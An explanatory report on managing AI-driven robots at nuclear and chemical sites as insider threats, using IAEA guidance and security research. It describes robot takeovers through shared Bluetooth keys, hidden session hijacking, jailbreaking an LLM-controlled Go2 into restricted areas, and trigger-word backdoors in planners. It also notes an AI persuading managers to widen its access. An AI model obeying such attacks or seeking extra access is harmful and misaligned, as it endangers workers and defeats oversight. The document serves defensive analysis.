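# Treating a deployed robot as a potential insider threat

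## What an insider is, and what a robot inside a facility can do

An insider threat is the danger that someone with authorised access to a site, its systems or its information will use that access to cause harm or help someone else do so. Nuclear plants, chemical works and warehouses manage this danger by checking people before they start work, restricting where they can go and watching what they do. AI-driven robots now enter some of the same buildings, with access that only vetted staff used to have, and outsiders have shown that they can take over such robots. A subverted robot keeps its authorised access while an outsider controls or steers what it does.

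The operator (the organisation that runs the site) can prepare for this in two broad ways. It can manage the robot as an insider, by adapting the rules it applies to staff, or as equipment, by using the engineering and network controls it applies to pumps and process computers. Judging between these approaches takes some knowledge of both insiders and robots.

A hypothetical chemical plant buys a four-legged inspection robot. Several times a day the robot walks a round of the plant, reads gauges and looks for leaks with its cameras, and sends its recordings over a radio link. It has an arm that opens doors and turns valves. The vendor runs a cloud service on its own computers that stores the recordings, schedules the rounds and delivers software updates. According to Le Fil Robotique's *ANYbotics commence à livrer son robot quadrupède antidéflagrant à des clients industriels* (2026), an AI-written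 digest of a trade-press story, the Swiss firm ANYbotics began delivering a real four-legged inspection robot, the ANYmal X, in November 2026 to customers including the Norwegian energy company Equinor. The ANYmal X is made for sites where flammable gas rules out ordinary electrical machines. ANYbotics did not give the number of robots or name the sites.

### Access, authority and knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, has analysed in some detail what makes insiders dangerous. Its 2020 guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, which is not binding on states, defines an insider as "an individual with authorized access" to nuclear material, facilities, activities or sensitive information who could commit or facilitate a harmful act. Read literally, this definition excludes robots. Whether the term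 should include machines is debatable, but the IAEA's analysis applies to them well enough if an insider is defined more broadly as someone or something with authorised access to a facility, its systems or its information that could use that access to cause or assist harm.

According to the IAEA, insiders have at least one of three advantages over outside attackers. The first is access to rooms, equipment and computer systems, including systems reached remotely. The inspection robot has a pass for certain doors, and its cameras record whatever lies along the route. The IAEA also advises operators not to permit remote access to critical systems, such as those relevant to safety. A robot can defeat the purpose of that advice even when the operator follows it exactly. For example, nobody can turn a manual valve from another country, because it has no network connection, but somebody might be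 able to once the plant gives that job to a robot with an arm and a radio link.

Authority is permission to carry out operations and sometimes to direct other people. The robot is formally allowed to operate only some doors and valves, but its practical authority is larger because staff act on its reports. If it reports that a valve is shut, a technician may open the pipe downstream. An outsider who falsifies that reading can therefore influence an employee who would not take instructions from a stranger.

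The remaining advantage is knowledge, which ranges from a rough idea of the site to expertise in getting round its protections. An inspection robot stores a map, a timetable and perhaps months of photographs, and the vendor's cloud service may hold copies. An outsider who takes over the robot can therefore start out knowing almost nothing about the plant and learn about it from the robot's files.

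Access, authority or knowledge alone can be enough to make someone an insider threat. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who rarely visits the facility but could issue a counterfeit delivery order. The robot offers an attacker some of all three. It also offers time, which the IAEA treats as a large part of the insider's advantage. An insider can pick the weakest target and the best moment, or spread the act over a long period, for example by tampering with safety equipment well before the sabotage it is meant to assist. Someone watching through the robot's cameras could also wait, and learn which shifts are thinly staffed.

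Insiders can also include people the facility does not employ. The IAEA says that operators should also consider vendors, contractors, inspectors and emergency crews with periodic access to be potential insider threats. The definition therefore covers the vendor's engineers who log in to service the inspection robot, even if it is read to exclude the robot itself.

### From unwitting to violent

The IAEA classifies insiders by their intent and what they are willing to do. An unwitting insider does not intend harm and does not know that an adversary is exploiting him or her. The IAEA's example is an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source, and so gives the sender information or access to the network. All other insiders are insider adversaries, who act knowingly and have a motive. A passive insider adversary only supplies information, and would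 probably stop if identification became likely. An active, non-violent one uses stealth or deceit, for instance by disabling alarms or opening doors for accomplices, and might risk the act being detected but probably not being identified as the person responsible. An active, violent insider adversary will also use force against people, and a non-violent one may become violent as circumstances change.

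A robot under an outsider's control most resembles an unwitting insider, because it has valid access and no motive of its own, and the adversary is elsewhere. But an employee who clicks on a bad link typically makes one mistake, which gives the intruder a foothold in a computer, while an outsider who controls the inspection robot can keep steering it. The robot may then resemble an active insider, opening a door, shutting off equipment, or, given its weight and strength, injuring someone. An operator who treats the robot as just another unwitting insider, and responds on the scale of awareness training and email filters, therefore underestimates the threat.

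Insider-threat practice mostly assumes a person with a motive. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, and notes that an external adversary may recruit or blackmail an employee. It gives three uses for preventive measures, which aim to stop an insider before any harmful act. They can look for behaviour or characteristics that may indicate motivation before access is granted, continue looking for them afterwards, and limit the insider's access, authority and knowledge. Only the third works without assuming anything about what the insider wants. A robot has no debts or grievances to discover. The adversary behind it may have them, but that person never applied for a job at the plant and so was never screened.

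### The layers of a robot, and who might reach them

What an outsider can make a robot do depends on which part of it they reach. In *OT Security*, an article about humanoid robots written for security staff, Underhill (2026) divides the robot into three layers: control of the body, a set of skills, and an agent layer that decides on tasks. For most industrial purposes, the description needs only two additions, a separate safety controller and a service that manages many robots. To see how these parts work together, suppose a supervisor at the chemical plant types, "Check the solvent store and close any valve that is dripping."

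The planner, which is Underhill's agent layer, is the AI that turns instructions and sensor input into a sequence of tasks. Here the sequence might be to walk to the store, open the door, look at each valve, close the third one and come back. The planner may run on a server in the building instead of on the robot. If it is built on a language or vision model, an outsider may be able to manipulate it without breaking into anything, by placing instructions in the text, speech or images it takes in. This is called prompt injection. A printed notice on the wall of the solvent store could in principle be enough. A slower method is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model or into firmware (the low-level software stored in a device) and that a chosen trigger activates later.

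Each step in the planner's sequence calls a skill, which is a program for one ability, such as opening a door or gripping a handle. An outsider who steals a password or gets onto the radio link, and can then send commands that the robot accepts, could call the skills directly and bypass the planner. Underhill recommends that operators treat every such call as a privileged action that requires an identity check and a log entry.

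Motor control is the layer below, which turns a command such as "grip the handle" into currents in the joints and keeps the robot upright. Interfering with it has the most direct physical effect, since it can make the robot fall or strike someone. This usually requires a deeper intrusion, such as altering firmware, than misleading the robot with a notice does.

The safety controller is separate hardware or software that limits the robot's speed, force and position regardless of what the planner commands. If it has its own processor and no network connection, an outsider who controls the rest of the robot may still be unable to tamper with it. If it shares a computer or an update channel with the rest of the robot, it is less isolated. Even a perfect safety controller only enforces physical limits. It can stop the arm from hitting a technician at full speed, but it has no information about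 whether a particular valve should be shut, so it would allow the robot to turn the wrong valve gently.

Underhill also says that an attacker who influences the planner may trigger legitimate actions for malicious reasons, so that the robot behaves exactly as its designers intended but in the wrong context. His examples are entering restricted areas, unlocking doors, moving stock, blocking emergency exits and damaging equipment. These are possibilities, not reported incidents, but none requires actions outside the robot's normal repertoire.

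The last layer is the fleet management service, which in the example is part of the vendor's cloud. A fleet is a group of robots that share a model, firmware, keys (the secret codes machines use to prove their identity) or a management service. The service sends out schedules, maps and updates, and the robots accept them because they come from the expected source. An intruder in the service may not need access to the plant's own network, and may reach every other customer's robots through it too. This layer is awkward for the operator because someone else usually owns it.

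### Hoxo at Melox

The nuclear industry has already tried a robot of this general kind, though on a smaller scale than the headlines implied. On 4 November 2025, the French nuclear fuel company Orano and the technology firm Capgemini announced Hoxo, which they called the first intelligent humanoid robot in the nuclear sector. They placed it at the École des Métiers of Orano Melox, a technical training school in the Gard region of southern France, where Melox staff would test it for four months (Orano, 2025). The companies did not announce any work for Hoxo in the Melox plant itself, which makes MOX, a nuclear fuel that contains plutonium.

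The work Orano had in mind would bring the robot closer to sensitive material. Nuclear Engineering International listed handing over tools during maintenance, taking radiological samples and helping to handle radioactive drums. *Physical AI*, an undated Capgemini post about the trial, described a digital copy of the robot practising tasks such as opening a valve and climbing a ladder in simulated versions of Orano's facilities. The partners were evaluating an AI model with a reasoning layer that interprets goals and scenes and a fast control layer that converts them into movement. Such a system combines much of the planner and the skills in one trained model, which may leave the operator fewer points at which to inspect or refuse an individual action.

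Hoxo has no connection to an external network, to reduce its exposure to attack, according to the French technology site Aruco. That removes the cloud as a route for attack, at least during operation, but leaves other routes. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Hoxo's body was designed in China, and Aruco judged from its appearance that it was a Unitree G1, a commercial model. Other parties therefore handled the hardware and any firmware that came with it before Orano received them. The robot also reads labels, according to Capgemini's post, so it takes in text from its surroundings even when it is offline.

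The four months would have ended in early March 2026. In Capgemini's *2025 Integrated Annual Report*, Pierre Simonnet, the quality and performance director at Melox, says "we tested Hoxo" and that the robot "could enhance industrial performance". Neither company appears to have published results since, or to have announced a move from the school into the plant. Hoxo is therefore good evidence that a nuclear operator wants such a robot among its staff, but not yet evidence of how well one performs there.

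### The measures an operator already has

Five insider-threat measures could be applied to a robot. Vetting means checking someone before granting access and repeating the checks while the access lasts. The checks can cover an employee's identity, criminal record and finances, while for the inspection robot they would have to cover something like its model, firmware and supplier. Least privilege means giving an actor only the access and authority it needs for its current task, so a robot on its way to read gauges in the pump house has no working pass for the solvent store.

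The two-person rule requires two authorised, competent people to be present, each able to see and challenge the other. It depends on both understanding the task well enough to notice when something is wrong. A zone is a physical area or a segment of a computer network whose entry rules the operator sets according to the harm possible inside it. The solvent store and the canteen would be separate zones, and the computers that run the reactors would be in a different network zone from the office email. Behavioural monitoring looks for misuse by comparing what an actor does with what the operator expects it to do. For example, a guard might notice a clerk in the wrong corridor, or software might flag a robot for stopping four minutes at a door it normally passes.

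The IAEA recommends defence in depth rather than reliance on any one of these safeguards, so that an insider adversary has to get past several layers of administrative and technical measures. If each of two safeguards misses one attack in ten, and they miss independently, both miss only one in a hundred. If they share a weakness, the same attack can defeat both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the figure can rise towards one in ten. At the chemical plant, the vendor's cloud service might issue the robot's door permissions, store its movement logs and relay its camera images. An intruder in that service could widen the robot's access and edit the record of where it went, defeating both least privilege and behavioural monitoring.

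## How outsiders have taken control of robots

Security researchers have taken over several commercial robots, usually without touching them. Some attacks work from within Bluetooth range, while others require access to the robot's network or the vendor's cloud service. Attacks on the planner require the attacker to give it words or images, or to tamper with the model before the robot reaches the site. An operator can use these requirements to judge who might attempt an attack. A visitor in the car park might manage one over Bluetooth, but planting a backdoor in a model usually takes someone in the supply chain.

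Much of the evidence concerns Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, says this is because researchers can obtain and afford Unitree's robots. A lack of similar findings about an expensive industrial robot may therefore mean only that fewer people have examined it.

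### Within Bluetooth range

Many robots use Bluetooth, a short-range radio, during set-up to receive the local Wi-Fi network's name and password from an app on the owner's phone. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that attackers could use this link to break into Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots encrypted the set-up messages, but all of them used the same built-in keys, which Makris had published that July. Anyone with the keys could pass as an authorised user and run commands as root, with full administrative control of the robot's computer.

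Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only rebooted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could go much further, such as by installing hidden software that copies data out and stops the owner from updating the firmware, which is the usual remedy. Makris was also worried that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2. He said he had tried to warn them before going public and that they ignored him.

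Shared keys make a flaw like this much worse. A stolen employee password gives the thief one account, but the secret inside one Unitree robot also worked on other units and other models. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found the same practice in the G1 robots they examined, which all protected their configuration files with one key. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could remove that layer of protection on the rest. Even so, they called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

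Makris and Finisterre also said that the Bluetooth flaw was "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over without human help. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as total but marked it as not automatable. That marking is hard to reconcile with the claim that the flaw could spread from robot to robot on its own.

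A test of robot-to-robot spread followed in 2026. The researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, and on 27 August he disclosed two separate ways to gain root on the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a distinct model. One of them starts from Bluetooth range and affects firmware up to version 1.5.2, according to *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. This attack required the particular robot's key, which only Unitree's cloud service could unlock. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the service unlocked the key for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach further flaws in the Wi-Fi set-up software and take over the computer that controls the robot's movement. Unitree's individual keys therefore gave less protection than they appeared to, because every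 robot depended on the same faulty check.

Laflamme used one compromised G1 to attack another in the same room. His test makes the earlier warnings about spread more credible, but a test of two robots is weak evidence of what would happen in a warehouse with dozens, where some are switched off or out of range and some run different firmware.

Laflamme said an attacker could use a G1 to spy through its cameras and microphones, replace its AI models with backdoored ones, or switch off collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so it could hurt someone by walking into them. The ability to switch off collision detection matters for the chemical plant in the earlier example, because a protection that can be switched off with root access to the main computer is not an independent safety controller, even if the vendor sells it as one.

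Keeping a robot off the internet does not prevent attacks over Bluetooth. Orano's offline humanoid, Hoxo, may have been a G1. If so, someone within Bluetooth range could have tried the 2025 attack unless Orano had fixed the firmware or disabled Bluetooth. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to disable Bluetooth and put the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network, though he says that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

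### From the same network

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes Laflamme's other attack, which uses the network instead of Bluetooth. Someone on the same network as a G1 EDU could gain root without logging in. Part of the weakness was in the robot's chatbot, which accepted uploaded files with almost no checks. A plant that bought a G1 EDU to carry drums would probably never use the chatbot, but would still have the flaw.

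INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a flaw in the Go2 robot that let an outsider on the same network store a program on the robot and attach it to a button on the handheld controller. The program ran as root when somebody pressed the button, and it stayed in place after a restart. An employee doing normal work could therefore set off the attack days after the outsider had left the network.

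The Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use, has flaws similar to those in Unitree's robots. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of its control app. The most direct one lets anyone who has joined the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without a password. That person can then watch the cameras, steer the robot and use its emergency stop.

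The other two Vision 60 flaws affect the robot's legitimate operator. One lets an intruder with an altered version of the app join a session already under way, see the video and partly control the robot, without disconnecting the operator or giving any sign of being there. An investigator might later blame the operator for something the intruder did. The other flaw lets an attacker on the local network cut the operator off and prevent them from regaining control. A facility whose emergency plan is to have the operator take over by radio could not carry out that plan during such an attack.

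An attacker who subverts a robot can also use it to attack other computers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed an AI hacking agent on a G1's processor and directed it at Unitree's cloud service. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared several attacks. The server refused an anonymous login, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not log in with the credentials they had recovered from the robot. They argue that a robot could attack systems inside an isolated facility in the same way. But the test targeted the manufacturer, so it does not show how well the agent would do against a plant's internal network.

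### Through the vendor's cloud

A recent cloud flaw exposed a whole fleet of household vacuum cleaners. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that each connected Shark vacuum held a digital certificate that proved its identity to the cloud service, but the certificates' permissions were far too broad. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the right hardware, he could see the live camera feed, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

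Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region of the cloud service, and about 674,000 of them gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not take over those machines, so these figures are counts of machines that might have been exposed, not machines that were hacked. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, ran the service for every owner, so a single mistake put many machines at risk. This also allowed the company to fix the problem on its own servers in July 2026, without owners having to install anything.

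An industrial vendor's cloud service could have the same kind of weakness, and the buyer of an inspection robot would have no way to see it.

### What the G1 sends home

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also examined what the G1 sends to its maker, recording ten minutes of its traffic on 9 September 2025. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes to servers they identified as Chinese infrastructure. The reports covered battery condition, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and which software services were active. At that interval, a ten-minute recording could capture only two or three reports.

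The researchers also found software in the robot that could stream audio, video and three-dimensional maps, but they could not confirm from their limited inspection that any of this left the robot. Their abstract nevertheless describes the G1 as "continuously exfiltrating" data from several kinds of sensor. They measured about 1.03 megabits per second on the main connection, thousands of times more than the reports would need, but they do not show what the rest of the traffic contained. Whether the robot transmits sound or pictures is therefore an open question.

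Alias Robotics, which Mayoral-Vilches founded, sells robot security, and the paper ends by recommending AI-driven defences like the one the company develops, so its broader conclusions should be treated with caution. Makris and Finisterre found the Bluetooth flaw independently, so the evidence for it does not come only from the company. Even the confirmed reports might be unwelcome at a sensitive site, since the recipient would learn when the robot was working and what condition it was in.

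### Through what the robot hears and sees

All the attacks so far exploit ordinary software mistakes, and most would work on a robot without AI. If a robot has an AI planner, an attacker may also be able to manipulate it through the wording of a request. Companies that build planners on language models usually instruct the model to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is wording that gets it to comply anyway.

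In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tried to jailbreak Unitree's Go2, a robot that accepts spoken commands. They had extracted its system prompt, the hidden instructions that Unitree gives the language model, so they could imitate the robot's planner using OpenAI's service. They searched for effective prompts on this imitation with two automated methods, PAIR and RoboPAIR, then read the resulting prompts aloud into the Go2's phone app. The robot's owner would have seen none of the failed attempts because the search took place elsewhere.

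The harmful tasks were the same ones the researchers had used on the Jackal, a wheeled robot, and included detonating a bomb. In another test, they asked the Go2 to enter an off-limits area. It generally refused a direct request, but simple jailbreak templates often got it to go in. If only a planner's instructions keep a robot out of the solvent store, someone who can talk to the robot may be able to send it there.

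In these tests, the researchers gave the robot orders through its owner's app. They showed that someone with that access can get past the manufacturer's limits. A stranger would first need to steal a phone, borrow an account or find a robot that obeys anyone within earshot. Language models have also changed a great deal since 2024, so the Go2's behaviour then is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work on a current planner.

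An attacker can also use images to mislead a planner. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) review earlier attacks in which researchers added specially designed text or a visual patch to the robot's input. Only one of the three such studies they compare used a real robot. The attacker often has to design new text or a new patch for each instruction, so the method is hard to use for someone who cannot predict what staff will ask the robot to do.

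### Through the supply of models and firmware

A backdoor avoids that difficulty, because its trigger works whatever the rest of the instruction contains. Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University developed their attack for a common arrangement in robotics. A large language model runs on a central server, where the attacker cannot alter it. To adapt the model for a kitchen or a warehouse, a developer trains a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that accompanies each instruction and steers the model's answer. The attacker either supplies the training examples for the soft prompt or has access to the place where the developer trains it.

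The researchers used 5,000 examples of household tasks, and in most experiments they poisoned a tenth of the data by adding a trigger word to the task and a harmful plan as the answer. Training then reduced the sum of two errors:

error on ordinary tasks + error in producing the harmful plan when the trigger is present

Reducing the error on ordinary tasks keeps the planner useful, so nobody has a reason to replace it, while reducing the other error installs the backdoor.

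The researchers tested this attack on seven language models, all much smaller than today's leading ones. With a trigger word in the instruction, the attack success rate, a measure of how reliably the planner produced the harmful steps, was between 97.3% and 100%. Without a trigger, the planners avoided harmful steps in 99.4% to 100% of cases. The method also worked with 20 different triggers in one soft prompt, and the least effective still succeeded 98.1% of the time. Other words set off the harmful plan by accident in only 1.6% of cases, compared with 40.3% when the researchers picked triggers by older methods. An attacker with many triggers can switch words before anyone notices the same odd one recurring.

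An operator who tested such a planner before accepting it would probably see nothing wrong. In a household simulator, backdoored versions of five of the models completed ordinary tasks about as often as clean versions did. Llama 2 averaged 70.7% with the backdoor and 68.8% without it. Some individual results changed sharply, with Llama 2's success at a computer task falling from 96.9% to 61.5%, but others improved. A buyer who has never seen the clean version cannot tell whether a poor score comes from tampering or an ordinary weakness.

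The researchers also ran the attack on a real robot arm mounted on a wheeled base. When they asked it to serve an apple and included a trigger word, it put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion at a toy hand. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but the paper gives no success rate for physical trials, so the percentages above apply to plans, not to injuries.

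Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, finds the threat realistic because many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one that a third party has trained (gHale, 2026, *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words*). The attacker would still need to get the trigger into an instruction later. At the chemical plant, an accomplice who writes work orders could insert it, or perhaps software that copies text from a supplier's documents into the orders. The team has since published a defence called PROTEA, which checks a robot's plan step by step.

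Altered firmware is another way to take control of a robot through the supply chain. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that Unitree encrypted its firmware updates with a method whose key material was accessible to an attacker, who could then alter an update that the robot would still accept. The problem appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in February 2026. At that time there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update into Unitree's delivery process, so an attacker would have needed to find one or load the firmware before the robot reached its buyer.

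### What the makers have fixed

Unitree's response to researchers has improved. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025 and say it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. By contrast, Unitree paid Laflamme for his findings, and he described working with its security team as close to ideal.

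The G1 EDU flaws are not fully fixed. In July 2026 Unitree changed its cloud service to check that an account owns the robot before releasing the robot's key. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the change blocks the Bluetooth attack as Laflamme demonstrated it. An attacker now needs either the target robot's key or an account linked to that robot. Anyone who collected keys before July may still be able to use them against robots with the old firmware.

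It is unclear whether Unitree's firmware updates fix the flaws. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any release fixed either one. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this. HOL's vulnerability listing, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* (2026), still showed no reported fix for the Bluetooth flaw when HOL checked its sources on 11 October. Owners should install the new version, but they have no independent confirmation that it works.

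Installing updates promptly does not guarantee safety either. The 2025 Bluetooth flaw affected Go2 firmware up to version 1.1.8. The network flaw that INCIBE listed in February 2026 affected versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and version 1.1.11 on the EDU model. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. An owner who kept the robot updated over that year could have moved from one vulnerable version to the next. INCIBE's July 2026 advisory on the Vision 60 says that no solution has been reported.

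A database that the Robotic Hacking Community opened to the public on 2 December 2026 gives some idea of how typical these cases are. The group, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, collects published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they depend on. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, using data that the security firm VicOne helped build. Of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed, attackers could exploit 897 (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required someone to touch the hardware.

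The database contains 255 flaws specific to robots. An attacker could use 167 of these over a network without logging in or needing a user to make a mistake. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this is not a count of proven attacks. The figures also depend on which machines researchers chose to examine, so they do not show what share of all robots have an unfixed flaw.

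### Demonstrations and real incidents

Researchers carried out all the takeovers described above, in simulators, in laboratories or on a handful of machines. The official records also contain no sign of criminal use. CISA's assessment of the 2025 Bluetooth flaw, made ten days after disclosure, recorded only a proof of concept. INCIBE marks all three Vision 60 flaws as not exploited, while HOL and OffSeq list the G1 EDU's Bluetooth flaw and the newest Go2 flaw as not known to be exploited. None of these papers, advisories and news reports describes an outsider using a hijacked robot to sabotage a working facility.

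This is not strong evidence that sabotage has never happened. A label such as "not known to be exploited" changes only if someone notices an attack and reports it, and an intruder in a Vision 60 session can stay hidden from the robot's operator. A company that discovered an attack might prefer not to publicise it. There have also been few opportunities for sabotage so far, at least in the nuclear industry, where Hoxo's makers have not announced any deployment beyond a training school.

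The demonstrations also leave out most of the obstacles a real saboteur would face. Laflamme's two robots shared a room, with no locked doors or guards between them and anything valuable, and nobody was trying to protect the toy hand in Binghamton. An outsider who took over the inspection robot at the chemical plant would still have to find the right valve, get through the doors on the way to it and finish before a technician became suspicious. The evidence that outsiders can gain control of a robot is good, but these experiments do not measure how much damage an outsider could then do at a defended site.

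## The case for managing robots as insiders

An outsider who takes over a chemical plant's inspection robot controls a machine that is already inside the fence and that staff expect to see near the valves. Supporters of the insider view argue that organisations have long experience with this problem, because a spy or a bribed employee also misuses access that the organisation chose to grant. Most of these supporters write about AI models in offices and government agencies, so their arguments need some adapting to fit a robot with legs and an arm.

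### Trust and access

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Paul Martin used to head the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define a human insider as a person who "betrays trust" by acting in ways that could do harm. An employer who gives an employee access to anything valuable is trusting them, and an insider exploits that access or intends to. Martin and Mercer say the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

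Martin and Mercer also count unwitting insiders, so a subverted robot can qualify even though "betrays" is an awkward word for a machine with no loyalties to change. They say the insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state or a crime group. A subverted robot comes close to that case, because the outsider uses the robot's access for its own purpose. If they are right, people who have spent their careers looking for spies may know the most about the plant's new problem.

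Martin and Mercer consider cyber security necessary but insufficient against AI insiders. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, but the plant example illustrates what they might mean. A firewall can keep a stranger off the network, but once the stranger controls the robot, the order to close a valve reaches the arm from a machine with permission to close valves. Someone then has to judge whether this valve should be closing now, which is the kind of judgement personnel security staff make about employees.

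### Eight ways in which insiders differ

Martin and Mercer say that case histories of human insiders differ in five main ways: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing and access. For AI they add vulnerability, physicality and accountability. They discuss AI systems in general, and some of the eight variables apply to the inspection robot better than others.

External influence is the extent to which someone else manipulates, directs or coerces the insider. For a subverted robot, it is close to the maximum. Intentionality is the extent to which the insider knowingly does something illicit. The robot would score near zero on this even during a carefully planned sabotage, because someone else does all the planning. A security team that rated the robot alone might classify the incident as an honest mistake. It makes more sense to rate the robot and the person controlling it as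 a pair.

Timing refers to when the insider first becomes inclined to do harm. Most known human insiders turn after joining. A robot with a backdoored planner would be a threat on arrival, while one attacked over Bluetooth would become a threat later. Nobody has counted enough cases to know which is more common for robots. Martin and Mercer also warn that an AI system may change when its owner upgrades it, if the upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original. An employee changes little in the months after a background check, but a robot may be running different software by then.

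Access tends to grow. Employees often keep old permissions when they change jobs, which security staff call privilege creep. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system might also persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its work. Access could also grow without any persuasion from the robot. An outsider could make the inspection robot fail its round at the solvent store every morning until a tired supervisor added that door to its pass.

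Covertness is harder to assess. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be more difficult to detect than human ones because they work faster, absorb more information and seem strange to people. The last reason is plausible for a robot, since a technician who would wonder why a colleague was loitering by a pump may assume that a robot doing the same is recalibrating something. But a plant can record every command a robot receives, which it cannot do with an employee. Whether the plant can trust that record depends on who else can edit it.

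People and AI systems both have weaknesses that others exploit, though Martin and Mercer stress that the mechanisms differ and are less well understood in AI. They speculate that a prompt telling a language model it is a happy and loyal employee might make it more trustworthy. Even if that worked, the prompt would not stop an intruder who bypassed the language model and commanded the robot's skills directly.

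The case is stronger for robots than for most other AI systems because robots can act physically. Martin and Mercer wrote that most AI systems still had little ability to act directly on objects, and so had less scope for sabotage or violence than people, but that robots and drones were rapidly reducing that difference. The inspection robot can already open a door and turn a valve. Robots still clearly differ from people in accountability, since a court can punish a technician but nobody has settled who answers for an AI system's actions. The plant would have to decide in advance who answers for its robot.

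### Measures before and after granting access

Martin and Mercer sort protective measures into three groups. One group, pre-trust measures, comes before the organisation grants access. For a job applicant these include checks on identity, criminal record and work history. None of these checks transfers directly to an AI system, so Martin and Mercer offer analogies. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. The place where a company designed and trained the model resembles an applicant's nationality and education, and the training data resembles the people an applicant associates with. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could maintain something like criminal records for AI systems. The plant would need equivalent documents for the robot's firmware and its vendor as well as for the planner. The seller usually writes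 the model card, so somebody would have to check it, as with a CV.

In-trust measures apply once the organisation has granted access. They include software that flags unusual behaviour on a network, tools that stop data from leaving it, and confidential channels for reporting a colleague who is acting oddly. The reporting channel is easy to extend to robots, because a technician who sees the robot filming a door it normally walks past only needs to know whom to call. The technician may also be more willing to report a robot than a friend.

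The third group, foundations, consists of the governance and culture that support everything else. Martin and Mercer suggest no AI equivalent for these, perhaps because they apply to AI with little change. They argue that insider risk comes from intelligent opponents who adapt to each defence, so no single measure is enough and somebody has to manage the whole system.

### Who is responsible for the robot

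Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that for AI this responsibility is missing. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and their memo is about models in US government agencies and contractors, not robots. They describe an insider risk as someone or something that has authorised access to something important and takes actions that can do damage, whether intentionally or not. An AI model can meet both conditions. Yet most of the official definitions they reviewed refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover AI, which they call a coverage gap. They add that AI models may therefore pose a higher risk than human staff, for whom programmes are already running.

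The IAEA's definition has the same limitation, because it refers to "an individual". An operator who followed that wording closely would screen the technician who accompanies the robot and leave the robot out of the programme, although the guide does not rule out a broader definition.

Plant staff may already be monitoring robots that the definition of an insider leaves out. Plants employ engineers and network staff to look after machines, and those who regard a robot as equipment would say that these staff are already responsible for it. Pistillo and colleagues say only that insider programmes "may not naturally cover" AI, and they do not examine whether the agencies' computer-security rules cover what those programmes omit.

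The gap is most plausible where several departments share the robot. At the chemical plant, site security might issue its pass, the network team might run its radio link and maintenance might plan its route, while the vendor keeps its logs. If the robot began stopping outside the solvent store every night, each of them might have part of the evidence. If an employee did the same, a manager would be responsible for noticing. Giving the robot a named manager who receives reports from all four would take little effort and would be useful even if the rest of the analogy failed.

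Pistillo and colleagues also recommend testing a model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if it gets past both. An organisation should decide beforehand which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and how to revoke that access. They want the organisation to keep confirming that the model is reliable after buying it.

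### Assuming that the model is compromised

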